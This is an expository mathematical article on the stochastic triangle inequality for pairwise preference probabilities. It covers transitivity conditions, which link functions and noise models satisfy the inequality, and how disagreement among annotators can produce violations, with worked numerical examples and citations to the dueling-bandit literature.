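# The stochastic triangle inequality for pairwise preferences: which models satisfy it, and whether human comparisons do

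## Preference gaps and what the triangle inequality requires of them

The stochastic triangle inequality (STI) is a condition on the results of paired comparisons, in which people see two options at a time and pick the one they prefer. If most people prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, the inequality limits how large a majority can prefer A to C. Researchers use paired comparisons when scores on a fixed scale are hard to give or hard to trust, as with the taste of food or the quality of a list of search results. Conditions like the triangle inequality matter to them because they link comparisons, so that comparing A with B and B with C gives some information about A and C.

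Take a simple task. A hundred people each read a question and two answers to it, and mark the better answer. Seventy of them mark answer 1 and thirty mark answer 2. The preference probability p(1,2) is the probability that answer 1 wins one such comparison, here about 0.70. Every comparison has exactly one winner, so p(2,1) = 1 − p(1,2) = 0.30. The gap is what remains after subtracting an even split:

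Δ(1,2) = p(1,2) − 1/2 = 0.20.

Gaps run from −0.5 to 0.5, and swapping the two options flips the sign, so Δ(2,1) = −0.20. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, use the gap to measure how hard a pair is to tell apart. The number of comparisons needed to settle a pair grows roughly as 1/Δ², so a gap of 0.05 takes about sixteen times as many comparisons as a gap of 0.20.

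*Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) explains that economists who study demand usually interpret the probability as the share of a population that prefers one option, while psychologists interpret it as the variability of one person's choices across occasions. The algebra is the same for both interpretations.

Here, a ranking places i above j exactly when Δ(i,j) is positive. The top option then beats every other option more than half the time, so it is the Condorcet winner. A Condorcet winner can also exist without a full ranking, if the options below it beat one another in a cycle.

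Many models go further and give each option i a utility u_i, a single number for its worth. They set p(i,j) = F(u_i − u_j), where the link function F turns a difference in utility into a probability. F rises with the difference and satisfies F(x) = 1 − F(−x), so equal utilities give a probability of 0.5. In the Bradley–Terry model, F is the logistic curve. Equivalently, the model gives each option a positive strength μ and sets p(i,j) = μ_i/(μ_i + μ_j). Three answers with strengths 4, 2 and 1 then have p(1,2) = p(2,3) = 0.67 and p(1,3) = 0.80. Transitivity and the triangle inequality constrain the probabilities directly, so neither needs a link function.

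### Grades of transitivity

Ordinary transitivity requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. When preferences are probabilities, the rule has several versions, which differ in how large the majority for A over C must be. He and Natenzon illustrate them with p(i,j) = 0.6 and p(j,k) = 0.8, which are gaps of 0.10 and 0.30. The table adds the triangle inequality for the same two probabilities.

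| Condition, for i above j above k | Requirement on the end-to-end gap | Resulting limit on p(i,k) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | Δ(i,k) ≥ 0 | at least 0.5 |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | Δ(i,k) ≥ the smaller of Δ(i,j) and Δ(j,k) | at least 0.6 |
| Strong stochastic transitivity (SST) | Δ(i,k) ≥ the larger of Δ(i,j) and Δ(j,k) | at least 0.8 |
| Stochastic triangle inequality (STI) | Δ(i,k) ≤ Δ(i,j) + Δ(j,k) | at most 0.9 |

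Strong transitivity implies moderate transitivity, which implies weak transitivity. He and Natenzon use a slightly stricter moderate condition that excludes some ties, but they note that no finite set of data can tell the two versions apart. *The Limits of Maxing, Ranking, and Preference Learning* (Falahatgar, Jain and colleagues, 2018) uses "medium" for moderate and lists the triangle inequality as a separate assumption alongside the grades of transitivity.

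*On testing transitivity in online preference learning* (Haddenhorst, Bengs and Hüllermeier, 2021) describes weak transitivity as the necessary and sufficient condition for a complete ranking that agrees with every pairwise preference. The condition seems to add almost nothing in the table because such a ranking, if it places i above k, already means that Δ(i,k) is positive.

Strong stochastic transitivity (SST) also constrains how strong preferences must be. If users prefer A to B 55% of the time and B to C 60% of the time, they must prefer A to C at least 60% of the time. Yue and Joachims (2011), in *Beat the Mean Bandit*, call this a monotonicity or internal consistency property. Statistical work on rankings still usually assumes SST. *Rank Aggregation under Weak Stochastic Transitivity via a Maximum Score Estimator* (2025) surveys the Bradley–Terry model and several methods that drop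 its exact formula, and finds that all of them rely on SST.

### A ceiling on the end-to-end gap

The triangle inequality came out of a practical problem in search. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues, 2009) considers a company that installs a search engine on a new customer's internal network. The engine has several ways of ranking documents, and nobody knows in advance which suits this customer's collection. Users won't grade the results, but if the engine mixes the results of two ranking methods into one list, their clicks indicate which method they prefer. The paper calls the general task the dueling bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses two options to compare, sees only which one won, and tries to converge on the best. It assumes a ranking, SST and the STI, and uses the STI to bound what users lose while the learner is still searching.

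They read the inequality as a statement of "diminishing returns", and a small rearrangement shows why. Subtract Δ(j,k) from both sides of the STI, and remember that an option compared with itself has a gap of zero:

Δ(i,k) − Δ(j,k) ≤ Δ(i,j) − Δ(j,j).

The left side is the gain from replacing j with the better option i when the opponent is k. The right side is the gain from the same replacement when the opponent is j itself, where the odds start even. So an improvement helps at least as much against an equal opponent as against a weaker one. For example, with Bradley–Terry strengths of 4, 2 and 1, doubling an answer's strength from 1 to 2 raises its gap over the weakest answer from zero to 0.17, and doubling it again adds only 0.13.

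The STI often holds regardless of how people compare the first and third options. No gap can exceed 0.5, so this happens whenever the two intermediate gaps add up to 0.5 or more. If 75% of people prefer answer 1 to answer 2, and 75% prefer answer 2 to answer 3, the STI holds even if everyone prefers answer 1 to answer 3. The inequality can fail only when at least one of the intermediate preferences is fairly weak, as among options of similar quality.

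Applying the triangle inequality twice to four ranked options gives Δ(1,4) ≤ Δ(1,2) + Δ(2,4) ≤ Δ(1,2) + Δ(2,3) + Δ(3,4). Repeating this step shows that, for any number of ranked options, the gap between the best and the worst is at most the sum of the gaps between neighbours.

### Why no triple can break both conditions

SST bounds the end-to-end gap from below and the STI bounds it from above:

max(Δ(1,2), Δ(2,3)) ≤ Δ(1,3) ≤ Δ(1,2) + Δ(2,3).

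Three sets of gaps show what can happen.

| Δ(1,2) | Δ(2,3) | Δ(1,3) | Floor from SST | Ceiling from the STI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.35 | satisfies both |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | breaks only the STI |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | breaks only SST |

These failures are easy to imagine. Gaps of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.30 could arise if answer 2 contains one small slip and answer 3 contains two, because many readers overlook a single slip but far fewer overlook a difference of two. Gaps of 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10 could arise if answers 1 and 3 differ so much in style that readers struggle to compare them, although each is easy to compare with answer 2. The second case also violates moderate transitivity, since 0.10 is below both intermediate gaps.

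No triple can violate both the STI and SST. Let a = Δ(1,2), b = Δ(2,3) and c = Δ(1,3). The ranking makes a and b positive, so a + b is larger than either of them. If the triple violates the STI, then c > a + b > max(a, b), and SST holds. If it violates SST, then c < max(a, b) < a + b, and the STI holds.

Any triple of options that breaks SST satisfies the STI, so failures of SST are not evidence against the triangle inequality, however many there are. A collection of more than three options can still break both conditions, in different triples. For example, the gaps 0.10, 0.10 and 0.30 among answers 1, 2 and 3 break the STI. If a fourth answer has Δ(3,4) = 0.20 and Δ(2,4) = 0.05, then answers 2, 3 and 4 break SST.

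Both conditions have relaxed forms that allow violations up to a constant factor. Relaxed SST requires γΔ(i,k) ≥ max(Δ(i,j), Δ(j,k)) for some γ ≥ 1, and relaxed STI requires Δ(i,k) ≤ λ(Δ(i,j) + Δ(j,k)) for some λ ≥ 1. The triple 0.20, 0.20, 0.10 satisfies relaxed SST with γ = 2, and the triple 0.10, 0.10, 0.30 satisfies relaxed STI with λ = 1.5. Any finite set of ranked options with positive gaps meets both relaxed conditions if the factors are large enough, so the useful information is the smallest factors that work.

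Haddenhorst and colleagues point out that neither relaxed SST nor moderate transitivity implies the other. Gaps of 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10 satisfy relaxed SST with γ as low as 2 but violate moderate transitivity. Gaps of 0.40, 0.01 and 0.01 satisfy moderate transitivity, but they satisfy relaxed SST only if γ is at least 40.

### Order and size

The three grades of transitivity depend only on how the gaps compare with zero and with one another. He and Natenzon count six possible orders, by size, for the three gaps among three options when weak transitivity holds and the gaps are all different. Moderate transitivity allows the four orders in which Δ(1,3) is not the smallest, and SST allows the two in which it is the largest.

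Whether the STI holds depends on the sizes of the gaps, not just their order, because the inequality adds gaps together. Gaps of 0.20, 0.20 and 0.30 satisfy it. Replacing every gap x with 2x² leaves 0 and 0.5 unchanged and keeps all gaps in the same order. The gaps become 0.08, 0.08 and 0.18, which violate the STI but still satisfy SST. Two models can therefore order all options and gaps identically even though only one satisfies the STI. For models with a utility scale, the shape of the link function determines whether the STI holds.

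Data can also fail to settle whether a triple satisfies a condition. Each condition permits equality, so a triple can lie exactly on the boundary. Distinguishing such a triple from one that narrowly violates the condition is like distinguishing a coin of known bias from one whose bias differs by an arbitrarily small amount. Haddenhorst and colleagues prove that any sequential test of moderate, relaxed or strong transitivity with guaranteed error rates needs an infinite expected number of comparisons in the worst case. The same difficulty arises at the boundary of the STI, where Δ(1,3) equals Δ(1,2) + Δ(2,3). It doesn't arise for weak transitivity as long as no gap is too close to zero.

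### Gaps as distances

The name "triangle inequality" comes from geometry, where a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. The resemblance is exact if SST and the STI both hold and one ignores the sign of the gap. Let d(i,j) = |Δ(i,j)|. This quantity is zero between an option and itself, positive between two different ranked options, and the same in both directions. To be a distance it must also obey the geometric inequality whichever of the three options serves as the detour. With a, b and c as before, that means three inequalities:

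- c ≤ a + b, which is the STI.
- a ≤ c + b, which holds because SST gives a ≤ c.
- b ≤ c + a, which holds because SST gives b ≤ c.

Gaps of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.25 are thus the side lengths of a triangle whose longest side joins the best and worst answers. Gaps can form a triangle without satisfying SST. For example, gaps of 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10 also form a triangle, but they violate SST if the smallest gap is the one between the best and worst answers.

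If the gaps keep their signs, the inequality must be restricted to options in ranked order. Suppose Δ(i,k) ≤ Δ(i,j) + Δ(j,k) had to hold for the three options in every order. Reversing the order gives Δ(k,i) ≤ Δ(k,j) + Δ(j,i). Each reversed gap is the negative of the original, so this becomes Δ(i,k) ≥ Δ(i,j) + Δ(j,k), and the two inequalities together force equality. All the options would then lie along a line, with gaps that add exactly. Because no gap can exceed 0.5, this would limit how many options could be equally spaced. With six answers spaced 0.10 apart, the best and the worst would already be at the maximum gap, so a seventh could not be added at the same spacing.

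### Preference cycles

Everything so far assumes a ranking, but sometimes there is none. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes a student who lets his advisor choose between two meeting places at a time. She picks the alumni center over the library two thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni center two thirds of the time. Each place beats one rival with a gap of 1/6 and loses to the other by the same amount, so there is no Condorcet winner and no triple in which i ranks above j and j above k.

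The advisor teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the meeting place nearer to that day's classroom. Her preferences are transitive on each day, and the cycle appears only when the student pools the days. Pooling the votes of different people can also produce a cycle, which social choice theorists call the Condorcet paradox.

Applying the STI formula to a cycle gives meaningless results, because whether the inequality holds depends on the order of the options. In the order alumni center, library, coffee shop, the end-to-end gap is −1/6 and the other two gaps add up to 1/3, so the inequality holds. In the order alumni center, coffee shop, library, the end-to-end gap is 1/6 and the other two add up to −1/3, so it fails. The absolute gaps are all 1/6, like the sides of an equilateral triangle, so gaps can behave as distances even when the preferences don't form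 a ranking. Haddenhorst and colleagues warn that a method based on sorting will always return a complete ranking, even from cyclical preferences, and that the ranking will then depend on the order in which the algorithm compared the options.

### The older triangle inequality of choice theory

Psychologists and economists had a different "triangle inequality" for choice probabilities decades before 2009. Regenwetter and colleagues trace it to Marschak (1960) and Morrison (1963), and write it as p(i,j) + p(j,k) − p(i,k) ≤ 1. It holds whenever each choice comes from some transitive ranking, even if the ranking changes from day to day or person to person.

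Suppose a second advisor prefers A to B on 90% of days and B to C on 90% of days. Each preference fails on 10% of days, so both hold on at least 80% of days, and on those days he must also prefer A to C by transitivity. If his student reports that he chose A over C only 70% of the time, no mixture of transitive rankings can explain it. In this form, the inequality sets a lower bound on p(i,k), while the STI sets an upper bound. The second advisor's gaps of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20 easily satisfy the STI.

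With the options in reverse order, the choice-theory inequality becomes p(i,k) ≤ p(i,j) + p(j,k). This looks much more like the STI, but it places no limit on p(i,k) when i ranks above j and j above k, because both probabilities on the right then exceed one half and their sum exceeds 1. In terms of gaps, the inequality is Δ(i,k) ≤ Δ(i,j) + Δ(j,k) + 1/2, and the added 1/2 makes it true whenever both gaps on the right are positive.

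Data that pass the choice-theory test can therefore still violate the STI. Suppose everyone in a population has a fixed, transitive ranking of three answers: 40% rank them 1, 2, 3; 20% rank them 1, 3, 2; 20% rank them 2, 1, 3; and 20% rank them 3, 2, 1. Then 60% prefer answer 1 to answer 2, 60% prefer answer 2 to answer 3, and 80% prefer answer 1 to answer 3. The gaps are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.30. Under the STI, the last gap could be at most 0.20, so at most 70% could prefer answer 1 to answer 3.

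## Which link functions satisfy the inequality

In a model with a utility scale, p(i,j) = F(u_i − u_j), so the shape of the link function F decides whether the triangle inequality holds. Only positive differences matter, because swapping two options just flips the sign of the gap, so let

G(x) = F(x) − 1/2 for x ≥ 0.

G converts a lead in utility into a gap. A lead of zero gives a gap of zero, a larger lead never gives a smaller gap, and no gap exceeds 1/2.

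### The exact condition

A function G is subadditive if G(a + b) ≤ G(a) + G(b) for all a, b ≥ 0. The STI holds for every assignment of utilities exactly when G is subadditive.

To prove this, let three options be ordered by utility, with option 1 ahead of option 2 by a, and option 2 ahead of option 3 by b. Option 1 leads option 3 by a + b, so the three gaps are G(a), G(b) and G(a + b), and the STI for this triple is G(a + b) ≤ G(a) + G(b). Every triple therefore satisfies the STI if G is subadditive. If G is not subadditive, then G(a + b) > G(a) + G(b) for some a and b, and three options with utilities a + b, b and 0 violate the STI.

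A link must be subadditive to satisfy the STI for every assignment of utilities. A link that isn't subadditive can still satisfy the STI on a particular set of options, as long as none of their utility differences form a pair that violates subadditivity.

SST requires much less of the link. The lead a + b is at least as large as either a or b, and G never decreases, so G(a + b) is at least the larger of G(a) and G(b). Any increasing, symmetric link therefore gives SST. This argument gives no upper bound on G(a + b).

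Subadditivity involves every pair of leads, which makes it awkward to check directly. It is easier to check whether G is concave, meaning that its slope never rises as x grows, and concavity is enough. A concave curve lies on or above the straight line from the origin to any later point on it. Draw that line to the point at a + b. At a, the line has height G(a + b) · a/(a + b), and at b it has height G(a + b) · b/(a + b), so

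G(a) ≥ G(a + b) · a/(a + b) and G(b) ≥ G(a + b) · b/(a + b).

The two fractions add up to 1, so adding the inequalities gives G(a) + G(b) ≥ G(a + b).

This proof needs only that G(x)/x, the gap per unit of utility, never rises as x grows. *Estimating location parameters in entangled single-sample distributions* (2019) proves that if a random quantity X has a symmetric density with a single peak at zero, then P(|X| ≤ x)/x never rises as x grows. When F is the distribution function of X, P(|X| ≤ x) equals 2G(x), so every such F satisfies the STI.

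Concavity of G is a separate condition from concavity of the utilities. Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe a version of the dueling bandit problem with a continuous space of options, where a strictly concave function assigns each option a utility. This assumption restricts the utilities but not the shape of the link function.

### The standard links

Yue and colleagues state without proof that the Bradley–Terry model and the Thurstone model with equal noise satisfy both SST and the STI. The STI follows because both link functions are concave where F ≥ 1/2. The slope of the logistic curve is F(1 − F), and the slope of the cumulative normal curve is the bell-shaped normal density. Both slopes are largest at F = 1/2 and fall as F rises from there.

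The Bradley–Terry model even has an exact formula for the end-to-end gap. Its G(x) equals half the hyperbolic tangent of x/2, and the addition rule for that function gives

Δ(1,3) = (Δ(1,2) + Δ(2,3)) / (1 + 4Δ(1,2)Δ(2,3)).

When both intermediate gaps are positive, the denominator is greater than 1, so the end-to-end gap is less than their sum. For example, two gaps of 0.20 give an end-to-end gap of 0.345 rather than 0.40.

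The linear link, F(x) = (1 + x)/2 for a utility difference x, satisfies the STI with equality because preference gaps add up. *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits* (Ailon, Karnin and Joachims, 2014) uses it, with utilities from 0 to 1, to turn the dueling problem into an ordinary bandit problem, where the learner sees a numerical reward for each option. The paper's experiments also include a "natural" link, u/(u + v) for options with utilities u and v. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with utilities as strengths, so it also satisfies the STI.

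At the other extreme, the better option always wins with the same probability, however large its lead. G then equals a constant g for every positive lead, so the STI requires only g ≤ 2g, which holds because g is positive. Yue and colleagues mention earlier work on searching and sorting that assumed a constant error rate like this.

The table compares these links for utilities of 2, 1 and 0. Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The linear link uses a scale from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1.

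| Link | G(x) | Each intermediate gap, G(1) | End-to-end gap, G(2) | Ceiling, 2G(1) | End-to-end gap if both intermediate gaps are 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1/(1 + e^(−x)) − 1/2 | 0.231 | 0.381 | 0.462 | 0.192 |
| Normal, unit noise on each option | Φ(x/√2) − 1/2 | 0.260 | 0.421 | 0.520 | 0.194 |
| Cauchy | arctan(x)/π | 0.250 | 0.352 | 0.500 | 0.183 |
| Laplace | (1 − e^(−x))/2 | 0.316 | 0.432 | 0.632 | 0.180 |
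| Triangular | x/3 − x²/18, up to x = 3 | 0.278 | 0.444 | 0.556 | 0.189 |
| Linear | x/4, up to x = 2 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.200 |
| Constant gap of 0.10 | 0.10 for every x > 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.100 |

The last column is the fairer comparison because a unit of utility means something different for each link. In that column, every link except the constant-gap model predicts an end-to-end gap between 0.18 and 0.20. The standard models therefore all come close to the ceiling when preferences are weak, so they are hard to distinguish empirically. The logistic and linear predictions, for example, differ by less than 0.008. Even a researcher who knew both intermediate gaps exactly would need about 14,000 comparisons of the first and third options for that difference to equal two standard errors.

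### Links that break the inequality

Let G(x) = x²/8 for leads between 0 and 2. This link is increasing and symmetric, and a lead of 2 makes the preference certain. With utilities of 2, 1 and 0, the intermediate gaps are 0.125 each and the end-to-end gap is 0.5, twice the 0.25 that the inequality allows. So 62.5% prefer option 1 to option 2, 62.5% prefer option 2 to option 3, and everyone prefers option 1 to option 3. Every other triple of distinct utilities on this scale also fails, because (a + b)² exceeds a² + b² by 2ab, where a and b are the two intermediate leads.

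The STI also fails, at least for closely matched options, with any continuous G that curves upward from zero, even if the curve flattens later. An S-shaped G, which rises slowly, then steeply, then slowly again, satisfies the STI for some triples and breaks it for others.

A threshold is the extreme case. Suppose people notice no difference in quality when the lead is below 1, and pick the better option 75% of the time when it is 1 or more. If three answers have utilities 1.2, 0.6 and 0, each neighboring pair has a lead of 0.6 and a gap of zero, while the first and third have a lead of 1.2 and a gap of 0.25. Majorities do not rank two options with a gap of zero, but the inequality still fails if leads below 1 produce a gap of 0.01. The answers then have a clear ranking, and the gap of 0.25 between the first and third is far above the ceiling of 0.02.

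Subadditivity thus requires people to be somewhat sensitive to small differences. If a lead of D gives a gap of g, and we divide that lead into n equal steps, applying the inequality repeatedly gives g ≤ n · G(D/n), so each step must have a gap of at least g/n. For example, if everyone prefers the better option when its lead is 2, at least 55% must prefer it when its lead is 0.2, but the quadratic link gives only 50.5%.

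The need for a condition on curvature is easy to overlook. In *ANACONDA*, a paper on learners whose users' preferences change over time, Kleine Buening and Saha (2022) assume both SST and the STI for some results. They justify these assumptions by remarking that utility-based models with a symmetric, increasing link σ satisfy both. They require σ(x) = 1 − σ(−x) and σ(0) = 1/2, but not concavity or subadditivity.

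The remark is right about SST but wrong about the STI. On utilities between 0 and 2, the quadratic link meets every requirement in the remark but violates the STI. Suk and Agarwal (2023) give another counterexample in *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?* As part of an impossibility proof, they construct three options with gaps of ε, ε and 1/2, for a tiny ε, and point out that these preferences satisfy SST but not the STI. The preferences also fit a utility model of the kind in the remark, with utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and a link F that joins F(0) = 1/2, F(1) = 1/2 + ε and F(2) = 1 with straight lines.

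The remark would be correct if it required the link to be concave for positive differences. The theorems in *ANACONDA* don't depend on the remark, because Kleine Buening and Saha assume the STI directly, but the theorems cover fewer utility models than the remark suggests. The remark also cites the survey by Busa-Fekete and colleagues, which uses the logistic function as its example of a link, and that function does satisfy the STI.

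### Links that come from noise

Many models derive the link from an account of how people choose. Each option has a true utility, and a person perceives that utility plus some random noise, then chooses the option with the higher perceived utility. Option i therefore beats option j when the noise on j exceeds the noise on i by less than u_i − u_j. If the noise terms are independent draws from the same distribution, F is the distribution function of the difference between two draws. It is symmetric because exchanging the draws changes the sign of their difference.

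Whether such a link satisfies the STI depends on the shape of the noise distribution. A single-peaked density is sufficient, even if it is asymmetric. This result relies on the theorem that the difference between two independent draws from the same single-peaked distribution is itself single-peaked. *On the (Im-)Possibility of Representing Probability Distributions* (Ewerhart and Serena, 2023) traces the theorem to *Matching in Paired Comparisons* (Hodges and Lehmann, 1954) and a later paper by Vogt.

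We can prove the theorem intuitively by cutting the noise density f into thin horizontal slices. Because f has one peak, each slice is a single interval, and the shorter intervals lie inside the longer ones. The density of the difference at z is ∫ f(x + z) f(x) dx, which measures how much f overlaps with a copy of itself shifted by z. This integral is the sum of the overlaps between all pairs of slices. Each pair overlaps most at z = 0, when the shorter interval lies entirely within the longer one, and the overlap never increases as z moves away from 0 in either direction. The sum is therefore also greatest at z = 0 and never increases away from it.

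The density of the difference is the slope of F, and it never rises to the right of zero, so G is concave and the STI follows. A common definition of "single-peaked" includes this concavity. *ROC and the bounds on tail probabilities* (2009) quotes the mathematician William Feller's version, in which a distribution function is unimodal at m if it is convex below m and concave above.

Most of the links in the table arise in this way. Ewerhart and Serena list normal and Cauchy noise, which lead to normal and Cauchy links. Gumbel noise, which follows a lopsided bell curve, leads to the logistic link, exponential noise to the Laplace link, and noise spread evenly over an interval to the triangular link. All these distributions are single-peaked, if a flat top counts as a peak.

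The linear link satisfies the STI, but no independent, identically distributed noise can produce this link, because the difference between two draws would have to be uniform. For any two such draws X and Y with difference D, and any number t, the average of cos(tD) equals the square of the average of cos(tX) plus the square of the average of sin(tX), so it cannot be negative. If D were uniform between −1 and 1, the average of cos(tD) at t = 3π/2 would be −2/(3π), or about −0.21.

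Ewerhart and Serena found many economics papers that assume a uniform difference anyway. They point out that in a contest between two workers, this assumption means the benefit of a little extra effort doesn't depend on how hard the opponent works. This is the borderline case of the STI, with no diminishing returns. Uniform noise terms that are perfectly negatively correlated do have a uniform difference, so a modeller can keep the linear link by dropping the assumption of independence.

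### Noise that comes in lumps

Independent noise can violate the STI if its distribution doesn't have a single peak. For example, suppose a grader compares two answers by adding a random bonus of 0, 1 or 2 points, each equally likely, to the true merit of each answer and picking the one with the higher total. Three answers have merits of 1.8, 0.9 and 0. In any comparison, the two bonuses are equal with probability 3/9. The second bonus is larger by one point with probability 2/9 and by two points with probability 1/9.

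Answer 1 loses to answer 2 only if answer 2 receives the larger bonus, which happens a third of the time. The gap is therefore 2/3 − 1/2 = 0.167, and the gap between answers 2 and 3 is the same. Answer 1 loses to answer 3 only if answer 3 gets 2 points and answer 1 gets none, which happens one time in nine. The gap between answers 1 and 3 is therefore 8/9 − 1/2 = 0.389, which exceeds the maximum of 0.333 that the inequality allows.

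The inequality fails because the bonuses cluster around separate values, so G rises in steps. A lead of 0.1 or 0.9 is too small to overcome a one-point deficit in bonuses, but a lead of 1.8 is enough. The bonuses need not be whole numbers, since all three probabilities would stay the same if each bonus also varied by up to 0.04 in either direction. The failure also depends on the merits. With merits of 2, 1 and 0, and ties decided by a coin toss, the gaps are 0.278, 0.278 and 0.444, which satisfy the STI.

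A bonus of 0 or 1, again with equal chances, always satisfies the STI. The two bonuses are equal half the time, and the better answer then wins however small its lead. When they differ, the better answer has the larger bonus half the time. It therefore wins at least 75% of the time, so any positive lead gives a gap of at least 0.25. Two intermediate gaps then add up to at least 0.5, the largest possible gap. Yet G is not concave, because it stays at 0.25 until the lead reaches 1 and then rises to 0.5. Concavity is therefore sufficient for the STI but not necessary.

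Ewerhart and Serena use a similar example with continuous noise, spread evenly over the intervals from 0 to 1/3 and from 2/3 to 1, to show that the distribution of the difference between two draws need not be single-peaked. Its G is also not concave, but one can check case by case that it is still subadditive.

If the bonus takes m equally likely consecutive whole-number values, raising the lead from just under 1 to just under 2 multiplies the gap by 3 − 2/m. The STI allows at most a doubling, so it fails for three or more values. The factor is exactly 2 for two values and 2.33 for three, and it rises towards 3 as m grows. For ten values it is 2.8, with intermediate gaps of 0.05 each and an end-to-end gap of 0.14.

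The limit of 3 applies to independent, identically distributed noise of every shape. Alon and Yuster (1995), in *The 123 Theorem and its extensions*, prove that two such draws X and Y satisfy

P(|X − Y| ≤ 2) < 3 · P(|X − Y| ≤ 1),

and that no smaller constant than 3 will do. The unit of measurement is arbitrary, so the theorem applies to any distance and its double. With continuous noise, G(x) is half the probability that two draws differ by at most x, so doubling a lead can at most triple the gap. The same limit holds for noise with ties.

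The theorem also limits how badly noise of this kind can violate the STI. If a is the larger of two steps a and b, then a + b ≤ 2a, so G(a + b) ≤ G(2a) ≤ 3G(a) ≤ 3(G(a) + G(b)), which is the relaxed STI with λ = 3. For two equal steps, λ = 1.5 is enough, since G(2a) ≤ 3G(a) = 1.5(G(a) + G(a)). The grader with three possible bonuses needs only λ = 7/6.

The quadratic and threshold links exceed this limit. Doubling a lead multiplies the gap by four under the quadratic link, and can turn a gap of zero into a positive one under a threshold link. Neither link can come from independent, identically distributed noise. If people's comparisons followed one of them, there would have to be another explanation, such as differences too small for people to perceive.

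### Bounding the violation from the slope

A researcher who knows little about the shape of a link may still know roughly how steep it is. Suppose that, over the range of leads that can occur, the slope of G always lies between two positive numbers c and C. Then G(x) is at least cx and at most Cx, and

G(a + b) ≤ C(a + b) = (C/c)(ca + cb) ≤ (C/c)(G(a) + G(b)).

The link therefore satisfies the relaxed STI with λ = C/c.

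A slightly more careful argument roughly halves this factor when C is much larger than c. Let b be the smaller step. Going from a to a + b raises G by at most Cb, and G(b) is at least cb, so G(a + b) exceeds G(a) + G(b) by at most (C − c)b. The sum G(a) + G(b) is at least c(a + b), which is at least 2cb. The excess is therefore at most (C − c)/(2c) times the sum, which gives λ = 1 + (C − c)/(2c) = (1 + C/c)/2. No smaller factor works for every link with these slopes. For example, if G has a slope of 0.05 up to a lead of 1 and 0.20 after that, utilities of 2, 1 and 0 give gaps of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.25. The end-to-end gap is 2.5 times the sum of the other two, which equals λ when C/c = 4.

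Recent theory often assumes a minimum slope for other reasons. In *Replicable Dueling Bandits*, Deb, Saha and colleagues (2026) design learners that make the same sequence of comparisons when rerun with new users. For a fixed list of options with no utility model, they assume the STI directly. When an option's utility is a weighted sum of its measured features, they instead assume that the link is symmetric and increasing, with a continuous slope that never drops below a known positive constant. Their features and weights are bounded, so the slope also has a maximum, and the relaxed STI follows for some λ without assuming concavity.

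The slope bound can be very pessimistic. The slope of the logistic link falls from 0.25 at a lead of zero to 0.105 at a lead of 2 and 0.018 at a lead of 4. If leads go up to 4, C/c is about 14 and the sharper factor is about 7.6, even though the logistic link satisfies the STI with λ = 1. The bound ignores where the curve is steep, and being steepest at zero does not harm the inequality. The flattening can still matter to a learner for other reasons. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) notes that the Bradley–Terry model introduces a problem-dependent constant that measures how non-linear the logistic curve is.

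A slope of zero makes C/c infinite and the bound useless, but the link may still satisfy the relaxed STI with a modest λ. The quadratic link, for example, is flat at zero but satisfies it with λ = 2, because (a + b)² never exceeds 2(a² + b²). For the threshold link, the λ required depends on the gap below the threshold. If small leads have a gap of 0.01 and large ones a gap of 0.25, λ must be at least 12.5. If small leads have no gap, no finite λ is large enough.

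## Models with no single utility scale

Logistic preference models satisfy both SST and the STI, but *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* (2023) describes both properties as unlikely to hold in reality. Logistic models assume that everyone shares one utility scale, while real comparisons also depend on who is judging and how similar the two options are.

The mildest departure from models based on utility differences keeps the utility scale but lets the probability p(i,j) depend on u_i and u_j in any way, as long as it rises with u_i and falls with u_j. This model is called simple scalability, and He and Natenzon cite a 1969 proof by Tversky and Russo that it is equivalent to SST. Any triple that violates the STI satisfies SST, so it fits this model.

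### People who rank the options differently

Suppose annotators compare three answers, i, j and k. Each annotator has a fixed ranking and never makes a mistake. Of the annotators, 45% rank the answers i, k, j; 45% rank them j, i, k; and 10% rank them i, j, k. Then 55% prefer i to j, 55% prefer j to k, and everyone prefers i to k. The gaps are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.50, so SST holds, but the gap between i and k is five times the maximum of 0.10 that the STI allows.

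Each annotator alone satisfies the STI, because an error-free annotator's gaps are all 0.5 along their own ranking, and 0.5 is less than 0.5 + 0.5. Pooling annotators who disagree causes the failure. The majority ranking is i, j, k, which only 10% of the annotators hold.

The failure gets worse as that group shrinks. If it makes up a share s of the population and the other two groups split the rest equally, the intermediate gaps are s/2 each and the end-to-end gap stays at 0.5. The relaxed STI then holds only if λ is at least 1/(2s), so no single λ works for every population, but λ = 3 is always enough when the noise is independent and identically distributed. For small s, the gaps match the ε, ε and 1/2 in Suk and Agarwal's impossibility proof.

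If annotators are error-free and the majority ranking is i, j, k, the STI holds exactly when at least half of the annotators hold that ranking or one of its rotations, j, k, i and k, i, j. In the example only 10% do, so the STI fails. The condition follows from the value of Δ(i,j) + Δ(j,k) − Δ(i,k) for a single annotator, where each gap is 0.5 or −0.5. This value is 0.5 for those three rankings and −0.5 for the other three, and the STI requires its average over annotators to be at least zero.

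Disagreement can produce every possible STI failure among three options. Let a = Δ(i,j), b = Δ(j,k) and c = Δ(i,k) be any gaps that satisfy SST. The following population of error-free annotators reproduces them:

| Ranking | Share of annotators |
|---|---|
| i, j, k | 1/2 + a + b − c |
| i, k, j | c − b |
| j, i, k | c − a |
| k, j, i | 1/2 − c |

The shares add up to 1. None is negative, because c is at least as large as a and b and no larger than 1/2. Pooled comparisons of three options therefore can't rule out disagreement as the cause of an STI failure.

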